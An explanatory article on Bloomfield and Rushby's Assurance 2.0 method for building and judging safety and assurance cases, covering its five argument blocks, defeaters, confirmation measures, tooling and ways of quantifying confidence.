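# Assurance 2.0: Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases

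## What an assurance case is and why a new method was proposed

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and judging assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a critical property such as safety or security. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Companies write assurance cases for nuclear reactors, offshore oil platforms, railways and medical devices, and regulators read them before deciding whether a system may go into service. Robin Bloomfield, of the British firm Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the American research institute SRI International, proposed the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a paper they subtitled "A Manifesto" and revised in 2021. They thought existing cases had worked well for traditional systems, but they had seen them work poorly for autonomous systems that depend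 on machine learning.

### What an assurance case is for

Tests alone cannot show that a very dangerous system is safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) show this with a calculation for airliners in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of an aircraft type. That life is 100 million to a billion flights, so the failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion per hour. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the best prediction is roughly an even chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure. Reaching the airliner figure this way would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and even testing a thousand copies at once would take more than a century.

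Manufacturers get round this because they also know how they designed and checked the software. That knowledge gives them confidence, before the tests begin, that the software contains few or no critical faults. With that prior confidence, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. An assurance case sets out the reasons for the prior confidence.

Safety cases developed mainly in Britain where, after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, the nuclear industry wrote them as narratives about a plant's design. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the wider idea to a 1972 government committee under Lord Robens, which wanted the law to set safety goals and make those who create a risk responsible for controlling it. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the official inquiry recommended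 safety cases for the offshore industry. Reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade, although the timing alone does not prove that safety cases caused the fall. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, the rules for high-risk residential buildings came to require what is in effect a safety case for each building, according to Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*.

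The main alternative to an assurance case is a standard that lists what developers must do. DO-178C, the guideline for airliner software, has 71 objectives for the most critical software but no explanation of why they are enough. In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues (2023) complain that this hides the rationale from developers and discourages new techniques. The guideline still has a strong record. As of 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software rather than faulty requirements. But that record can be a poor guide for new kinds of systems.

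*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), by Bloomfield and Rushby, describes two groups who use an assurance case. Developers must satisfy themselves that the system is safe and that the case justifies this belief. Evaluators and certifiers then review the case and decide, or advise, whether to deploy the system. They may examine parts of the argument in depth, but they do not rebuild it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that these reviewers finish with a "sentencing statement", which records how they understood the system, what they thought of the case and what they decided. The case can only bring out reasons for safety that the designers built into the system, and cannot itself make the system safe.

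### A small example

A teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The example comes from C. Michael Holloway of NASA, who wrote the tutorial series *Understanding Assurance Cases* (2020), and Bloomfield and Rushby take it up in their confidence report. Jon's father wants a case for the claim that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway supports it with four subclaims:

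- Tim has met all the legal requirements for driving.
- Tim has not had an accident.
- Tim has a reputation for driving safely.
- Nothing is going on in Tim's life that might make him drive less safely than usual.

Each subclaim needs evidence. A driving licence would be enough for the first, and an insurer's record for the second. An argument step joins the four subclaims to the claim above them and gives a written reason why they justify it. The father is the evaluator, and the decision is whether Jon gets into the car.

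This way of laying out a case is called Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Adelard developed it, and Assurance 2.0 builds on it. The main alternative is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came from the University of York and is now set out in the SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021). GSN users write "goal" for claim and "strategy" for argument step, draw different shapes and point the arrows the other way. Rushby found a larger difference in that CAE puts more weight on the written justification for each step, while a GSN diagram can convey much of the argument by its structure. He thought both notations left parts of their meaning undefined, including the exact role of assumptions.

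### What Bloomfield and Rushby found wrong

All four subclaims about Tim could be true and he could still be dangerous, for instance because he has never driven at night. Logicians call such a step inductive because the subclaims make the conclusion more likely but do not guarantee it. In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the subclaims are. Bloomfield and Rushby found inductive steps common in current practice and objected that each one contains an unidentified doubt. Either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing, and the safety flaw may lie in the missing subclaim.

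The pioneers of structured safety cases accepted inductive arguments because they knew that no feasible evidence could prove a system safe. Rushby still described assurance cases as inductive in 2015, but he noted that nobody had a generally accepted way to measure the strength of an inductive argument, so the verdict depended on the reviewer's judgement. Assurance 2.0 uses an approach called Natural Language Deductivism, in which users read the argument as if it were a deductive proof whose premises are plausible but not certain. This places the doubt in particular premises, where a reviewer can find it.

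Another complaint was weak evidence. If Tim passed his test last month, his clean record gives the father little evidence that he drives safely, because most reckless beginners would have one too. In Bloomfield and Rushby's engineering example, a report that a system "passed N tests" is weak evidence of reliability if failures do not count, because almost any system will pass N tests eventually. It is more useful to know that the system passed N tests in a row and that nobody saw it fail at any other time. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to ask how well each item of evidence distinguishes a claim from its negation, and they use confirmation measures, which are formulas for the strength of evidence, to assess this.

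People who write a case usually want to deploy the system it supports. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticised the use of safety cases in 2011, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite that work for the view that the bias is endemic to them. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually review a case only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Excessive caution is also a problem, since it produces long cases full of evidence added "just in case" and can even lead evaluators to reject good systems.

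The steps of the argument in a traditional case can also take any form and have any kind of justification, which Bloomfield and Rushby thought left authors facing a "bewilderment of choice". Authors also improvised technical explanations, such as what makes a test procedure sound, within individual cases, where specialists could neither review them properly nor reuse them.

Finally, many developers see assurance as an extra job after the "real work" of design. By then the case can do little to improve the system, and the people writing it may have to search for reasons that the designers never thought about. Bloomfield and Rushby based this diagnosis on their own practice and on other critics. They did not count how many real cases have each fault, so the manifesto is better evidence that the faults exist than that they are widespread.

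### Why machine learning and rapid development made matters worse

Late assurance is difficult for conventional software and may be impossible for learned software. A neural network acquires its behaviour from training data, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn in the confidence report that such systems may lack the structure and design needed to recover reasons for trusting them. Developers of self-driving cars have relied on simulation and road experience instead. Rushby discusses this practice of "collecting miles" on an overview page at SRI International. He argues that, as with airliners, *n* safe miles give only weak confidence in the next *n* unless there is prior confidence. Rare events make the problem harder. Rushby had heard of one set of test scenarios in which 26 covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half needed 5,287. A car could therefore build up a long safe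 record because it has not yet encountered a rare situation that it would handle badly.

Fast development adds to the problem because a new release can invalidate evidence gathered on the old one. If developers write the case only once, at the end, it soon goes out of date. Bloomfield and Rushby want the case to begin with the design and grow with it, so the argument will be incomplete for much of the project. They allow inductive steps during this period, and suggest that software attach an unsupported "something missing here" claim to each one as a reminder.

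Bloomfield and Rushby are more cautious about learned systems in their later work. The 2024 paper mainly addresses traditional computer-based systems, such as flight controls and nuclear protection, whose developers follow rational design principles. The older kind of assurance case already worked for these systems. Other publications cover AI.

### Indefeasibility

Bloomfield and Rushby require a finished case to meet a single standard, indefeasibility, which they take from epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge). A case is indefeasible when its evidence and reasoning are so strong, and its developers have considered and answered objections so thoroughly, that they are confident no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Developers may stop adding to the case, and evaluators may stop probing it, once they have that confidence.

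The standard of indefeasibility allows some doubts to remain. Suppose engineers design a spacecraft to survive two faults and have good evidence that no expected mission will bring more. A third fault is still possible. The engineers can estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, decide that the risk is tolerable, and record it in the case as a residual doubt. A case does not meet the standard if there may be doubts that nobody has noticed, or if somebody noticed a doubt but nobody made a conscious decision about it.

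Unnoticed doubts make the standard hard to meet. No one has a complete list of possible objections to check, so a team can be confident that none remains and still be wrong. Varadarajan and colleagues describe the standard as having "thought of everything", which a careless team may believe sooner than a careful one. Much therefore depends on how hard people look for defeaters, the method's term for specific objections to a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the standard is very demanding, so they examine a case in four ways: by its logic, the probability of its claims, the objections to it and the risks that remain.

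### Why more rigour should make a case simpler

The slogan of Assurance 2.0 is "simplicity through rigor", which Bloomfield and Rushby admit may look like a paradox. They argue that rigor simplifies the work because a case's authors may use only five kinds of argument step, called blocks, so at each point they pick from a short list and know what they must then supply. Evaluators can ask whether the conclusion follows and, if it doesn't, what is missing, instead of having to decide how strongly a loose collection of subclaims suggests it.

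Holloway's version of Tim's case also has a problem with size. Any discussion of how young men drive has to go inside the argument, where the full statistics and risk factors would overwhelm it. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write a separate theory of how safely young men drive, which would get its own review. The father's case would cite the theory and show that it applies to Tim. Other cases could use the same theory, and a reader could grasp the outline of a large case from a list of its theories. In their two-page summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby even propose that standards bodies publish theories in place of guidelines.

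This makes a case simpler to follow and judge, but not necessarily easier to produce. Bloomfield and Rushby say that turning an inductive step into a deductive one can require additional evidence. Somebody also has to write the theories first. In the manifesto, they report "some success" in training engineers and managers in the underlying ideas, but they give no measured comparison with older methods.

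### Where the ideas came from

On their *Assurance 2.0* project page, Bloomfield and Rushby say that several of the ideas are not new, and claim only to have combined them coherently and effectively. The tree of claims comes from CAE. The five blocks come from a 2014 paper by Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova. *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (Bloomfield, 2024) lists the material behind the blocks, including cases for a nuclear sensor, medical devices, payment systems and an electronic voting machine. Confirmation measures go back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined "natural language deductivism" as a criticism, on the grounds that people do not reason that way in everyday arguments, and Bloomfield and Rushby adopted the label "with pride". Rushby had already called for indefeasible arguments in 2016 lectures, published as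 *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017).

Assurance 2.0 reflects the careers of both its developers. Bloomfield worked for Britain's nationalised electricity company on how to assess the protection software for what became the Sizewell B nuclear power station, then founded Adelard with Peter Froome. Rushby worked on computer security and helped to develop PVS, a program for checking mathematical proofs about software and hardware designs. Both took part in a research project on dependable computer systems that ran from 2001 to 2007. Adelard sells ASCE, an editor for assurance cases, so the firm has a commercial interest in the method's success.

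That editor became the basis of Clarissa/ASCE, the software for Assurance 2.0. Honeywell led the Clarissa project, with Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas as partners. ARCOS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA for certifying software faster, funded the project. In 2023, Varadarajan and colleagues demonstrated the tools on ArduCopter, open-source drone software, with an assurance case for surveillance flights inside a fixed area.

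The theory developed alongside the software. Bloomfield and Rushby issued the confidence report in 2022 and revised it in May 2024. That same month, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) set out the treatment of objections in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. In August, Anitha Murugesan and colleagues described a way to check the meaning of claims by machine in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), and the shorter paper on confidence followed in September. Bloomfield's 2024 slides also describe a project to adapt the approach for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews of digital safety systems. How to put a number on confidence was still an open question in March 2026, when Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) proposed a new method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

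## Building the argument and weighing the evidence

An Assurance 2.0 case starts from a broad claim, such as "the drone's software is fit for purpose", and extends downwards one block at a time. Each branch must end in evidence, a stated assumption or a residual doubt.

### The five blocks

Concretion usually comes first. It supports a vague claim with a more precise, measurable one, so "is correct" might become "satisfies DO-178C". The side-claim must establish that the precise claim captures the meaning of the vague one. That can be hard, since software may meet every objective of a guideline and still do something its users did not want.

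Substitution supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another. Usually the author changes either the object or the property and keeps the other fixed. A series of substitutions can lead from abstract descriptions of the system, such as its requirements, down to the code that runs. In an example from Varadarajan and colleagues, the claim that a program has no unreachable code rests on the claim that its tests achieved MC/DC, a strict measure of how thoroughly tests exercise its decisions. The side-claim must establish that the lower claim guarantees the upper one, usually by showing that a theory of this kind of testing applies to the program.

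Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as components, hazards or periods of time. The side-claim must establish that the parts cover the whole and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole. Two components may each be safe alone and still interfere with each other. If the author splits a claim by hazard, the side-claim must state that the developers identified every hazard and considered the hazards both singly and in combination. Evidence that a team diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis might support this side-claim.

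Calculation works out one value from others. The average time to fetch a record from a database, for instance, depends on how often the record is already in fast temporary storage and how long a fetch takes when it is not. The side-claim must establish that the formula suits the system and that its terms make sense, for example that y is not zero in x/y.

Evidence incorporation comes at the bottom of the argument, where it connects a test report, review or analysis to a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want this claim to state only "something measured", such as which tests the engineers ran and what results they got. A substitution above it supports "something useful", meaning what the results mean for the system. Any side-claim on the evidence step states what the author assumes about the measurement, for example that the engineers tested the version they will deploy. Bloomfield and Rushby also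 want the evidence packaged with a record of the tools and software versions used to produce it.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference between measured and useful claims with a problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But these figures covered only planes that had survived. Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. An author who writes down the measured claim first is more likely to notice the missing step from damage to survival.

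### Deductive steps and unavoidable gaps

Every reasoning step has the same logical form:

(side-claim AND all subclaims) entail the parent claim.

Logically, the side-claim is another subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby draw it separately because it states the conditions under which the other subclaims are enough.

Natural Language Deductivism applies this form to ordinary sentences, so the conclusion, like the premises, is only plausible. Reviewers accept a reasoning step because they understand its written justification, and an evidence step because of what somebody observed. The logic inside the case is deliberately simple. Specialists may need a long chain of inferences to prove an algorithm correct, but they construct that proof outside the case, with their own tools, and the author brings in the result as evidence.

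Because the logic is simple, software can check whether an argument is valid, meaning the top claim would be true if all the premises were. The steps must join up under a single top claim, and every branch must end properly. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, and people have to judge whether the premises are true. Clarissa/ASCE treats each step as accepted unless someone attaches a defeater to it. This saves work, but a step that nobody has examined looks the same as one that everybody has approved.

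Sometimes nobody can find the extra subclaim that would make a step deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Their longer report describes three ways to mark the gap: label the step as inductive, attach a defeater to it, or add an unsupported "something missing here" claim. Before submitting the case, the author must either turn the gap into an assumption with its own justification or accept it as a residual doubt after judging that the risk is small.

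### Theories, templates and automated checks

Theories stay outside the argument to keep it short enough to follow, as with the theory of young men's driving in Tim's case. A theory of MC/DC testing, for example, covers how engineers do the tests, what can go wrong and which claims the results can support. Sharing theories between cases also has a risk, because an error that the specialists miss when they review a theory will affect every case that cites the theory.

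A theory can include a template, a ready-made subcase with blanks to fill in. Varadarajan and colleagues wrote one for static analysis, which examines code without running it. Its top claim is roughly that tool T guarantees that code C has property P in environment E. For the ArduCopter drone, they filled in the Checker Framework as the tool and attached the evidence that the template required. They used four theories in the full case. Some templates also have preconditions. For example, one template works only for requirements written in Honeywell's CLEAR notation, so the author must confirm the notation before applying it.

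Clarissa/ASCE can build subcases from these templates. In 2024, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, described a "synthesis assistant" with five inputs:

- a top-level claim in a formal notation
- a description of the system and the documents about it
- a library of theories
- possible defeaters
- the available evidence

From these it generates a candidate argument as a diagram with a written summary. Varadarajan and colleagues tried this on a simulated software update that introduced a library with a known security flaw. Connected tools detected the change and reran the static analysis, which found that the code no longer had a required security property. The assistant then generated a new subcase and attached it to the affected claim as a defeater. This was a single staged change, but it shows how a case might stay current when releases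 are frequent.

The software can also check some of what the claims mean. Each claim needs an object, a property and an environment, such as "ArduCopter software", "fit for purpose" and "intended environment". The author can enter these by hand or have a language model extract them from the sentence. Clarissa/ASCE then translates the case into a program for s(CASP), a logic-programming system that starts from a question and searches for a proof. Argument steps become rules, evidence becomes facts and the top claim becomes the question. If s(CASP) cannot prove the top claim, the user can run the negated question to find out why, and the output lists the unresolved defeaters.

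Users can write further rules for s(CASP) to check. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* describes rules that catch contradictions, such as a case claiming both "X is safe" and "X is hazardous". Other rules look for missing support or for theories that do not belong together. In the ArduCopter example, a rule required every type of assessment to be complete, and s(CASP) reported that the case's security assessment was not.

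These checks depend on the rules that people write and on an accurate translation of each claim. They cannot detect when a claim is false of the real drone. In 2024, Murugesan and colleagues described the support from the open-source language models they were then using as "limited". They reported positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases, but did not report how often the model translated a claim correctly.

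### From a test report to a claim about reliability

The longest example in Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto concerns statistical testing, which some nuclear applications use. An analyst wants to claim, with a stated level of confidence, that a system's probability of failure on demand (failure when it has to act) is no higher than some figure. The evidence is a report on random tests that follow the pattern of demands expected in service.

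In the first version of the case, a single evidence incorporation step leads from the test report to the reliability claim. The analyst then doubts whether the assumptions behind the statistics hold. This one step both takes a fact from the report and draws an inference from it, so the analyst splits it in two. Evidence incorporation now supports the measured claim "Passed N tests", and a substitution leads from that claim to reliability. A side-claim on the substitution states that the statistical model is valid and that the analyst has applied it correctly.

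The measured claim is still too weak, because it does not account for failures. Suppose a system fails on one demand in 100. It will pass 1,000 tests after about 1,010 attempts, but its chance of passing 1,000 in a row is only about 1 in 23,000. The analyst therefore changes the claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". The last three words rule out selecting a lucky run from a longer record. The figure of 1 in 23,000 assumes that the tests are independent, and the side-claim about the testing model has to cover such assumptions.

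While considering that side-claim, the analyst also realises that the confidence figure covers only the uncertainty from running a limited number of tests, not mistakes in the testing. The analyst therefore adds a second branch to the argument with three subclaims: the test oracle (the means of judging whether each outcome was correct) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the actual software. This branch's side-claim, that nothing else threatens the soundness of the tests, needs its own evidence.

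Bloomfield and Rushby then consider putting chance and possible mistakes into one probability model, a Bayesian belief network. The model could justify more confidence, but experts would have to supply many conditional probabilities and might not give the same answers twice. Bloomfield and Rushby say it is "seldom credible" that anyone can supply all these probabilities. They are also unsure that they have listed every objection to the model, so they add an unsupported claim about "other doubts" to show that the list may be incomplete.

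### How much the evidence counts

After an author states the useful claim, someone must judge how well the evidence supports it. The probability of claim C given evidence E, written P(C | E), doesn't measure this support on its own, since it may be high only because the reviewer already believed the claim. For example, if a reviewer was 95% sure of the claim before seeing a test report and is still 95% sure afterwards, P(C | E) is 0.95 even though the report made no difference.

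Confirmation measures avoid this by making a comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, including these:

- Keynes: log [P(C | E) / P(C)]. This measures how much the evidence raises belief in the claim.
- Good: log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]. This compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.
- Kemeny-Oppenheim: [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]. This makes the same comparison as Good's measure on a scale from −1 to 1.

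On each measure, a positive result means the evidence supports the claim, zero means it is irrelevant, and a negative result means it counts against the claim.

Two invented cases illustrate the calculation. In the first, the evidence has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5, so the evidence is useful. In the second, the probability is 0.9 either way, so the measure is 0 and the evidence is worthless. If a reviewer gives the claim a probability of 0.5 before seeing the evidence in the first case and 0.95 in the second, Bayes' rule raises the first to 0.75 and leaves the second at 0.95. The final probability is therefore higher in the case with the worthless evidence, because the reviewer started out more confident.

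The manifesto applies this to a test oracle that engineers had validated extensively, but only on the previous version of the system. Some requirements have changed since then, and the old results don't show how the oracle handles the new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, unless the engineers know more about the oracle and the requirements, the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is zero and the old results have no value as evidence that the oracle is sound. That seems right for the changed requirements but harsh for the rest, since a badly broken oracle would probably have failed on the old version too. Either way, the engineers now know they need to validate the oracle against the changed requirements.

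The measures can also guide the search for more evidence. If the reviewer has accepted evidence E1, the further boost from E2 is

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1).

The boost is greatest when E2 is unlikely given E1 alone but likely given both E1 and the claim. After many successful tests, another success is expected, so a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, is likely to add more.

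The choice of measure can affect whether evidence is judged good enough. Clarissa/ASCE can help reviewers turn verbal ratings into numbers, with "neutral" as 0.5 and "confident" as 0.9. A move from neutral to confident scores 0.26 on Keynes' measure, using logarithms to base 10, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". But even a move from neutral to complete certainty would score only 0.30. On Good's measure, the move from neutral to confident scores 0.95, because the odds rise from 1 to 9. A single cut-off for Keynes' measure could therefore reject good evidence for a claim that already seemed fairly likely. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, and they recommend using more than one because each requires different judgements from the reviewer.

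### Whether side-claims only move the doubt

Govier uses "deductivism" pejoratively. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they are concerned with the structured arguments of assurance cases, not argument in general. But a critic could still object that an author can make any step deductive by adding the side-claim "if these subclaims are true, so is the parent claim", and that this would leave as much doubt as before.

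Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a side-claim states the doubt openly, so a reviewer can ask for evidence about it. They do not say that it removes the doubt. The statistical-testing example supports their argument, because the analyst saw what the confidence figure left out only after writing a side-claim about the testing model.

This works only if the side-claim is specific and strong enough. The ArduCopter case supports "fit for purpose" with the claim that the software has three "overarching properties": intent, correctness and acceptability. The side-claim is that these properties are among the approaches to compliance that people have explored. That alone does not guarantee that software with the three properties is fit for purpose. Clarissa/ASCE can report that a side-claim is missing, but people have to notice when one is inadequate. Even a good side-claim, such as "the team identified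 every hazard", depends on evidence that the team used a sound method, and sound methods can miss hazards.

### Whether people can judge the probabilities

Confirmation measures require people to judge probabilities, and psychologists have found that people often do this badly. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

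Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a more recent interpretation, in which people judge how strongly the description supports each claim, even when asked about probability. The description gives no reason to think Linda is a bank teller, but it supports the claim that she is a feminist. They explain another common mistake in the same way. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but people's average answer is 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people give such a high number because they are judging how strongly the positive result supports the diagnosis.

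Even if this is true, it is only a partial defence. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know how likely it is to be safe, as well as how much the latest evidence helped. Bloomfield and Rushby say reviewers should apply Bayes' rule to problems like the disease test. In an assurance case, they would also reject the popular answer about Linda, because they require evidence for every part of a combined claim and there is no evidence that she works in a bank.

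They also argue, more practically, that reviewers rarely need exact numbers and can instead rate probabilities as low, medium or high, and ask whether they would expect to see the same evidence if the claim were false. Numbers are mainly useful for "what if" experiments. In the oracle example, the important question was whether the requirements had changed, which an engineer can answer without estimating a probability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also gives its verdict on the AI company's safety case in words, finding "weak confirmation". Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but two reviewers can call the evidence "medium" and mean quite different things.

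## Searching for objections and deciding how much confidence is earned

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to raise objections to their own case as they write it, to guard against confirmation bias. An objection often begins as a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something wrong here". In Clarissa/ASCE, the user records it as a red oval pointing to the suspect part of the argument. Somebody must later investigate the doubt and either dismiss it or refine it into a specific defeater, such as "the justification for this step is inadequate". They record the investigation in a subcase beneath the defeater.

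### Kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, who developed a rival approach to assurance, added undermining defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) separates the three by what they attack, and Tim's case can illustrate each:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim might be false. "The police fined Tim for racing last month" attacks the claim that he is a safe driver.
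- An undercutting defeater finds a flaw in an argument step, so that the subclaims could be true and the conclusion false. "None of this covers driving at night" is an example.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, such as "the insurer's record leaves out accidents that nobody reported".

Assurance 2.0 lets a defeater point to any part of the argument, so these categories mainly help people think of objections. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest listing the likely defeaters for each of the five blocks and checking every step against the list. They hoped to automate some of this, but in 2024 people still had to propose the defeaters.

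### What happens to a defeater

If the defeater is a false alarm, the developers refute it. Suppose Jon's father objects that Tim has never driven at night, and Jon shows that they will be home before dark. The objection no longer affects the decision, but it can stay in the case as a comment, so the next person with the same worry finds the answer.

If the investigation confirms the defeater, the defeater is "sustained", and the developers must change the case, the system or both. They might add a missing subclaim, or fit a monitor that detects a dangerous condition while the system runs. They can then mark the defeater as addressed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a note about the original problem, because the old objection may make little sense beside the revised argument.

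The developers can also accept a sustained defeater as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough. Barrett and colleagues (2025) stress in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a case is incomplete until its developers have dismissed or accepted every potential defeater.

This gives developers a reason to dismiss objections too easily, or to raise only easy ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of superficial, "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the rationale, assumptions and severity of each one, especially when somebody dismisses it. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise note that a team could raise its count of resolved defeaters by adding trivial variations. They would judge the search as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the method's track record and how carefully people applied it.

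### True, false and unsupported

During development, it helps to see how much of the argument an unresolved defeater puts in question. Bloomfield and colleagues give every claim the value true, false or unsupported. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, unless the author has marked and justified it as an assumption, in which case it counts as true. A parent claim is true if its side-claim and all its subclaims are true, and unsupported otherwise.

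A false subclaim does not make its parent claim false. An argument step has the form "if A, then B", and concluding that B is false because A is false is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent. Suppose the argument that Tim is a safe driver depends on his having a reputation for driving safely. If he moved to town last week, he has no such reputation and the argument fails, but this does not show that he is a dangerous driver.

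Most defeaters are exploratory: they question part of the argument without stating its exact opposite. If an exploratory defeater is true, the claim it affects is unsupported rather than false. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to, as "the system is unsafe" is of "the system is safe", so establishing whether the defeater is true also establishes whether the claim is. The user has to label a defeater as exact because the software cannot reliably recognise a negation in ordinary language.

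| Value of the defeater | Effect of an exploratory defeater | Effect of an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| True | The affected claim becomes unsupported | The opposing claim is false |
| False | The case stands as if the defeater were absent | The opposing claim is true |
| Unsupported | The affected claim becomes unsupported | The opposing claim is unsupported |

Evidence can also show that a claim is false, for instance when tests meant to show reliability reveal failures. In May 2024 Clarissa/ASCE could not yet handle reasoning with false claims, although Bloomfield and colleagues had worked out the rules for it.

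A defeater can itself have defeaters. These must raise a new concern, because answering "not A" with "not not A" only repeats the original claim.

### Eliminative argumentation

In Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's method, eliminative argumentation, developers start from "the system is unsafe", list the reasons why that might be so and try to refute each one. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by eliminating the reasons why it might be false. Confidence then depends on how many of the identified doubts the developers have eliminated, although eliminating eight out of ten does not mean that the system has an 80% probability of being safe.

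Assurance 2.0 can represent an eliminative argument by attaching an exact defeater, "the system is unsafe", to the top claim. The argument's author divides this defeater into possible causes and refutes them. For example, a static analysis that rules out crashes refutes "the software may crash while running". Bloomfield and Rushby report that others have used eliminative argumentation successfully on real systems, but they prefer a positive argument with defeaters as a check on it. A negative argument encourages people to look for trouble, but it still depends on a complete list of possible causes, just as a positive argument depends on a complete list of hazards.

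### Putting a number on confidence

Soundness is a yes-or-no judgement. If developers do less testing and lower the required standard of evidence to match, the case may still be sound, but people should be less confident in it. Such reductions can be reasonable for less critical systems, and Bloomfield and Rushby wanted a way to compare the savings with the loss of confidence. They proposed calculating probabilistic confidence upwards from the evidence and assumptions, using either of two formulas:

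- Product: conf(parent) = conf(side-claim) × conf(subclaim 1) × … × conf(subclaim n)
- Sum of doubts: doubt(parent) ≤ doubt(side-claim) + doubt(subclaim 1) + … + doubt(subclaim n)

Here doubt is 1 minus confidence. The product formula assumes that the claims are independent, while summing the doubts does not need that assumption and gives a lower, more cautious confidence figure.

Both formulas give very low confidence for large cases. Suppose a step has three subclaims and a side-claim, each with confidence 0.99. The product is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. If four such steps support the next claim up, its confidence is 0.85. Repeating the pattern gives 0.52 at the third level and 0.07 at the fourth, where the case depends on 256 separate items. The sum of doubts gives zero confidence at the fourth level.

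The calculation also ignores the shape of the argument, so deleting a branch raises confidence in the top claim. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby replied that the deletion would usually break a deductive step, and that repairing it would change confidence in the remaining evidence. They gave little weight to the absolute figures and used them to compare arguments and find weak areas. They also calculated the figures only for cases that reviewers had already judged sound, so that a high number could not make up for a faulty argument.

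In August 2025 they added a note to that paper saying that they no longer recommended either formula for general use. The new method in Bloomfield and Rushby's report on quantifying confidence depends on why the subclaims support their parent:

- Diverse subclaims address the same concerns in different ways, so their doubts multiply. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, and confidence rises to 99.5%.
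- Subclaims that cover separate areas, such as different hazards, get a weighted average. If three areas carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk and have confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%.
- When each subclaim depends on the success of the one before, the product formula is still correct, provided that each figure assumes the earlier steps succeeded.

Assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim. In the testing example, 90% confidence that the two methods are independent reduces 99.5% to just under 90%, lower than the figure for testing alone. Independence matters even more when the evidence is weak. Two diverse subclaims at 49% each give 74%, but the correct figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap.

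### Graydon and Holloway's critique

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA tested 12 earlier proposals for calculating confidence. They altered the proposers' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. In one example, a system was safe if its developers had eliminated two hazards and the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

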